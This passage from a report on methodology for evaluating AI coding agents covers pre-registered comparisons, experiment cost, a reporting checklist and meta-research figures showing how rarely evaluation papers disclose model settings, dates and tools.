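The researcher should decide which comparison matters most before seeing the results. Six conditions allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and if none of the prompts had an effect, about one in twenty comparisons would still be significant by chance. In its protocol, the AI Security Institute asks researchers to establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis, run a pilot study, and report both negative and positive results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting them.

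The full experiment needn't be very expensive. Testing four prompts and two controls three times each on 150 tasks (100 helper tasks and 50 with unsuitable code) would take 2,700 runs. At 50 cents per run, roughly what GPT-5.2 cost with a context file in Gloaguen and colleagues' study, that is $1,350. Preparing the tasks would probably cost more. If each takes 40 minutes, as marking an issue did for ContextBench, all 150 would take 100 hours of a developer's time.

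### What the report should state

Another team can repeat or interpret the experiment only if the report includes:

- the exact model version, its provider and the dates of the runs
- the reasoning setting and the token budget
- the full text of every prompt, including those the researcher tried and dropped
- the scaffold's version, its tools and how it shortens long histories
- the number of runs per task, and any runs left out
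- how many failed runs somebody read, and what went wrong in them

Published evaluations seldom give this much detail. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields, and could analyse the full text of about a quarter.

| Information | Share of full-text papers that give it, where it applies |
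|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Tool use | 5.6% |
| All applicable settings | 1.2% |

Among coding papers, 2.4% disclosed all applicable settings, slightly above average, but only 5% gave the date of the evaluation, compared with 28% in medicine. The share of papers that disclosed all applicable settings rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

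These figures probably make reporting look somewhat worse than it is. A paper that gave its model no tools may not mention tools at all, and readers may correctly assume there were none. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, extracted the data, and the human checks reported by Gringras and Salahshoor cover items such as a paper's field and conclusions, not these settings. On the other hand, a paper counts as disclosing its prompting strategy even if the strategy was poor.

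Gringras and Salahshoor also found that the median paper's best model scored 10.45 points lower on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities than the strongest model available at the time. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. They had to estimate most evaluation dates, and the gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated the date and tested a model included in the index.

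To illustrate how the effects of weak elicitation could add up, they start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine successive downgrades, such as removing tools, ending at 9.9%. The final score is only illustrative, because six of the nine steps are interpolations and the three measured ones also switch to an older model. To measure one of these effects properly, a test must change only that factor, as the worked experiment does with its four prompts.

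The proposed VERSIO-AI checklist has 13 items, including the model version, tools, scaffold and number of runs. Under the proposal, journals would reject papers that omit any of three details: the exact model version, whether the paper claims to describe the best available models or a particular tier, and whether reasoning was on. For a test of context use, the prompts and scaffold matter at least as much as these three details. The checklist also has no item about reading failed runs.

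The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reading failed runs and keeping complete logs. It suggests using language models to scan large numbers of transcripts, as long as people check a sample of the results. Its guidance is mainly about simpler automated tests and excludes agent and propensity evaluations, though the network notes that many of the practices also apply to agents.

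A sound test also limits its conclusion to what was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. "AI agents ignore existing code" would be one such conclusion. The worked experiment supports only the claim that one model, in one scaffold, used a suitable helper in 20 of 100 tasks by default and in 45 after general advice to look for existing code.
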